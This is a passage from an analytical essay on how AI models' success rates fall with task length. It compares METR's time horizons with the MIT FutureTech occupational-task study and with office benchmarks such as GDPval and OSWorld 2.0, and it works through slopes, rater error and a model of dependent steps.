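| METR's suite and employees' requests | Messiness | Difficulty, impossible requests |
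| Test results and maintainers' decisions | The check | How much the finished work must include |

The comparisons within MirrorCode and within SWE-bench deserve the most weight, because each changes the fewest things. In MirrorCode, success falls as programs get bigger, even though the goal is exact and the agent can test most of its work. In SWE-bench, success falls when a person judges the code instead of the test suite, even though the code's length is unchanged. Length, or the difficulty that comes with it, and human standards therefore each lower success independently of the other.

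The comparison between MirrorCode and METR's suite is much looser. It fits the idea that clear goals and checks that are easy to run make long tasks manageable, but practice on similar programs would produce the same result, and a bigger budget might too. An experiment could separate these explanations by having agents rebuild the same program twice on the same budget, once with the original to consult and once with only a written description.

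Maintainers' decisions could also show whether messiness makes success fall faster with length, but the overall rejection rate of one half isn't enough. The rate would have to be broken down by task length. It may well rise with length, because large changes give a reviewer more to object to. But suppose maintainers reject half of the passing changes at every length, and an agent passes the tests on 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. Maintainers would then merge 45% and 15%. The log-odds of success would fall by about 1.5 between short and long tasks, compared with 3.0 under the tests. The agent would do worse at every length, but its success would depend less on length, because the stricter check would already make it fail many of the short tasks.

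## Professional tasks where success barely falls with length

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI responses to more than 6,000 occupational tasks, and found that success fell only slightly with task length. If success falls steeply with length, each new model suddenly masters tasks just beyond the last one's reach, like a crashing wave. If success barely falls with length, new models get somewhat better at tasks of every length, like a rising tide. The researchers concluded that AI progress looks more like a rising tide.

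### How the study recorded success and duration

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked the tasks where a language model could cut a worker's time by more than 10%. GPT-5 then turned each one into scenarios of about 150 words, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote responses. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks, 12,078 scenarios and 60,845 ratings.

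The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each one confirmed that a scenario was realistic, then scored five responses from 1 to 9 as a manager would. The researchers didn't tell the raters that AI had written the responses. A score of 7 or more meant that the manager could use the response without edits, and the study's main analysis counts this as success.

The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person, nearly always after reading the responses. Nobody timed a person doing the work. The median estimate was 2 hours 45 minutes. A tenth of the estimates were half an hour or less, and a tenth were 25 hours or more.

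### A slope of 0.08 per doubling

Across all models and tasks, the fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27·log₁₀(t)

where t is the estimated human time in minutes. A task ten times as long therefore has log-odds 0.27 lower, which takes a 60% success rate down by about 6.6 percentage points. That is a slope of 0.08 per doubling of task length. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data, they got −1.08 per tenfold increase, or 0.33 per doubling. METR's own average is steeper still, at roughly 0.6 per doubling, or 2.0 per tenfold increase.

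The table shows what these slopes mean for a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of median length.

| Task length | MIT slope (0.08) | METR's data, fitted by the MIT group (0.33) | METR's typical slope (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 89% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 71% | 79% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 48% | 38% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 30% | 13% |

The two figures for METR's data probably differ mainly because Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model. A single curve fitted to all the models' results is flatter because it mixes strong and weak models. For example, GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and GPT-5's was two hours and 17 minutes. If each model's log-odds of success fell by 0.6 with every doubling of task length, GPT-5 would succeed on 82% of 23-minute tasks and GPT-4 on 18%, for an average of 50%. On 47-minute tasks the rates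 would be 72% and 11%, for an average of 41%. The log-odds of the average would fall by only 0.36.

Mixing models has little effect on the MIT curve. When the researchers allowed each model its own average success rate, the slope was −0.25 per tenfold increase in task length, and most of the curves they fitted to single models were no steeper than the pooled one. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between 0.08 and 0.6, a sevenfold difference, rather than between −0.27 and −1.08, a fourfold difference.

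Ord's constant failure rate fits these results very badly. At that rate, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks lasting 2 hours 45 minutes would succeed on only 0.6% of tasks ten times as long, compared with 54% on the MIT curve.

### Explanations for the flat curve

METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, on which agents almost never fail, and O*NET has no tasks that simple. Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data and refitted it. The slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99, so O*NET's lack of very short tasks explains very little of the difference in slope between the two datasets.

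The mix of occupations doesn't explain much either. The study fitted separate curves for 22 families of jobs. The slope was significantly negative in 11 of them, ranging from −0.14 to −0.39 per tenfold increase in task length, and indistinguishable from zero in the rest. In computer and mathematical jobs, the family closest to METR's software tasks, it was −0.29, almost the same as in the whole sample. If the subject of the work explained the difference from METR's results, this family's slope should be much steeper.

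Errors in the estimated durations would also flatten the curve, as they do in METR's data. The researchers tested how large these errors would have to be to explain the difference in slope. They started from METR's slope of −1.08 and added random error to the durations in their own data until the slope flattened to −0.27. The median error had to reach a factor of 5.5, which they considered implausible.

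That test is too lenient because it treats the raters' estimates as the true durations and adds error to them. If the estimates already contain errors, the true durations vary less than the estimates do, so smaller errors are enough to flatten the fitted slope. The middle 80% of the estimates span a factor of 50. If error made up three-quarters of the variance in their logarithms, the fitted slope would be a quarter of the true one, and the median error would be only a factor of about 2.4.

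METR's figures imply that its own experts' time estimates have a median error of about 2.1 times. If the MIT raters were equally accurate, the true slope would be about 0.16 per doubling, which is twice the fitted slope but still about a quarter of METR's typical figure. The MIT raters may well be less accurate than METR's experts, since they judged each task from a 150-word scenario. Misreported durations could therefore explain more of the gap than Mertens and colleagues allow, but then many of the tasks in their data would be much closer in length than the raters thought.

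The researchers' preferred explanation is that their tasks differ in type from METR's. METR's tasks have fairly definite answers, such as a fixed bug, while theirs cover many kinds of knowledge and often have no single right answer.

### How many dependent steps an extra hour adds

The paper also includes a model of what the slope could mean. Suppose a task that takes a person time T contains N steps that depend on one another, and a fatal error in any of them ruins the result. The number of steps grows with length according to

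N = N₀·T^γ

If γ is 1, a task twice as long has twice as many dependent steps. If γ is 0, extra hours add none. An AI model gets through B steps before its first fatal error, and B varies from one response to the next:

log₁₀ B = μ + ε

Here μ is the AI's typical reach, and ε is random variation that follows a logistic distribution with spread s. The AI succeeds if B is at least N, which gives

log-odds of success = (μ − log₁₀ N₀)/s − (γ/s)·log₁₀ T

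The slope is therefore γ/s. A flat curve means either that longer tasks add few dependent steps or that the point of the first fatal error is very unpredictable.

If s is the same in both sets of data and γ is 1 for METR's tasks, the slopes of 1.08 and 0.27 give a γ of 0.25 for the occupational tasks. A job ten times as long would then have only 1.8 times as many dependent steps, and a 40-hour job would have 2.5 times as many as a one-hour job. If γ were 1 for the occupational tasks too, s would have to be 3.7 for them, and the middle half of the values of B would span a factor of about 100 million. That isn't credible, so within this model the number of dependent steps must grow slowly with job length.

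But the model doesn't account for failures unrelated to the number of steps. A rater may find a response vague, or its tone wrong for the occupation, as easily on a five-minute task as on a week-long one. If such failures were common, they would also flatten the curve, and the data can't distinguish this effect from a low γ.

### Video length as a predictor

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) gives a clearer example of tasks that get longer without adding steps. On Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes.

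Irrelevant footage might have hidden the effect of length, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, whose builders marked the video segments needed to answer each question. Doubling the length of the relevant segments lowered success by about 0.9 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more basic steps, because the questions stay about the same size. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a task takes a person, since people can skip through a recording. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that take people longer, but it shows that a natural measure of length can fail to predict success.

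METR considers the link between task length and success too weak for a meaningful time horizon if more than half of the models on a benchmark have a slope below 0.25 per doubling. The MIT slope is about a third of that threshold.

The rule is sensible given the MIT results. The pooled curve implies a 50% time horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. The task length at which each quarter's best models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, more than a twentyfold increase in a year. Yet their success on 90-minute tasks rose only from 60% to a little over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate for this reason.

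### A week's work in 700 words

The study's tasks are messy in that a person has to judge each response and there is often no single right answer. They are otherwise very tidy, because every scenario contains all the information needed and the AI answers once, without tools, files or follow-up questions. The researchers also told every model to write no more than 700 words. The table gives four of the study's examples, with a rater's estimate of how long each would take a person.

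| Estimated time | Scenario | What the response consists of |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Write three restaurant bills with discounts, two tax rates and a gift card | The bills |
| 30 minutes | Help a student with dyslexia revise an essay over a video call | An outline of the call |
| 4 hours | Prepare a 10–12 slide status presentation for a customer | Text for the slides |
| 1 week | Devise a nine-month programme to develop future managers | A description of the programme |

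The scenarios leave out more of the job as the job gets longer. The restaurant bills task includes all of the work. A week spent on the management programme would presumably include talking to supervisors, finding mentors and checking the budget, but the response is about a page and a half of text describing a plan.

The study's sample responses show the same thing. One scenario asks for a training session on new login software, including a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The paper's example of a good response says that staff will get links to both, but it contains neither. Its poor example has headings for both with nothing under them. A worker would have had to write the guide and the quiz, and the rater's time estimate should include that work.

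Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should, if anything, have lowered success on long tasks and made the curve steeper. They add that 84% of the responses were under 600 words, so the limit seldom constrained them. But the raters judged each response against its scenario, and GPT-5 was told to write scenarios that someone could answer well in three pages or less. The limit would therefore lower success on long tasks only if raters expected a week's worth of output.

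GPT-5's instructions also required it to match the difficulty to an experienced worker in the occupation, whatever the length of the task. So the study held roughly constant most of what normally grows with human time: the amount of output, the vagueness of the instructions and, to some extent, the difficulty. The curve should therefore be flat whether success falls with the amount the AI has to write, with messiness or with difficulty, so the result can't favour one of these three views over the others. It does count against the idea that human hours predict failure whatever the AI has to produce.

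### Why short tasks fail too

The MIT curve is also flat because success is low on its short tasks. The success rate on five-minute tasks is only about 70%, whereas an agent with METR's typical slope and the same success rate at the median length would reach 97%. Some of these short tasks are harder than their length suggests. In the restaurant example, the response the rater marked down charged two groups $6 each for half a plate of calamari, when the whole plate cost $6 after the discount. The task takes a person five minutes, but it involves several rules, and one mistake spoils the result.

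Ratings that don't clearly separate good work from bad would also lower measured success on short tasks. On a task of median length, models with more than 100 billion parameters succeeded about 64% of the time and smaller ones about 56%. The smaller group ranges from GPT-5-mini down to Gemma 3 1B, which has only a billion parameters, so one might expect a gap wider than eight points. If raters misjudged one response in five at random, every difference in success, including the one between short and long tasks, would shrink by 40%. That is far too little to explain a sevenfold difference in slope. Raters who had failed one of the study's attention checks also gave almost the same slope as those who had passed them all.

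### Office work with files and tools

Other tests of professional work leave less out. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, gives models tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. A task can come with up to 38 reference files, and the finished work may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. Experts needed more than an hour on average to compare one set of results. A 150-word scenario can't include this material, and the MIT group lists work with files and software among its method's omissions.

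Success does fall with length when agents have to do the whole job. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer workflows with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses by reading the company's policy, collecting receipts from email and a bank account, and filling in an old web portal. A new email can arrive that changes the claim. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

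If the short tasks average half an hour, the slope is at least 0.4 per doubling, five times the MIT figure and not far from METR's. There are few tasks at each length, so this is a rough estimate. The agents' 500-step limit might have cut off longer tasks, but GPT-5.5 did about as well with 150 steps as with 500.

Strict scoring explains some of the fall in *OSWorld 2.0*, since a longer workflow has more places to miss something. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 55% of the available partial credit but fully completed only 21% of the tasks. Many of the workflows also involve conflicting records or information that isn't stated outright, so length isn't the only thing that varies. The comparison with the MIT study therefore shows that success on professional tasks doesn't always stay nearly flat as they get longer, but it doesn't show whether the extra steps or the extra messiness cause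 the steeper fall.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on tidier work, using 100 office jobs with clear objectives and a program that scores the finished files. The jobs took people 2.3 hours on average. The best AI system scored only 17.9, but people scored only 27.8 on the same jobs, so at least part of the difficulty comes from the tasks or their scoring rather than a weakness specific to AI. The AI systems' performance varied with how long people took, but the jobs also differed in many other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length.

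Success can also fall fairly slowly with task length when users choose the tasks. Anthropic (2026) estimated success rates from November 2025 conversations with its Claude models. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. Among requests that businesses sent through the programming interface, success fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. It fell much more slowly in the Claude app, where a straight-line extrapolation reaches 50% at about 19 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the programming interface. People using the app can split a long job into pieces and correct Claude after each one. They also tend to bring tasks they expect to work, so the long tasks in this data are probably easier for Claude than most tasks of the same length.
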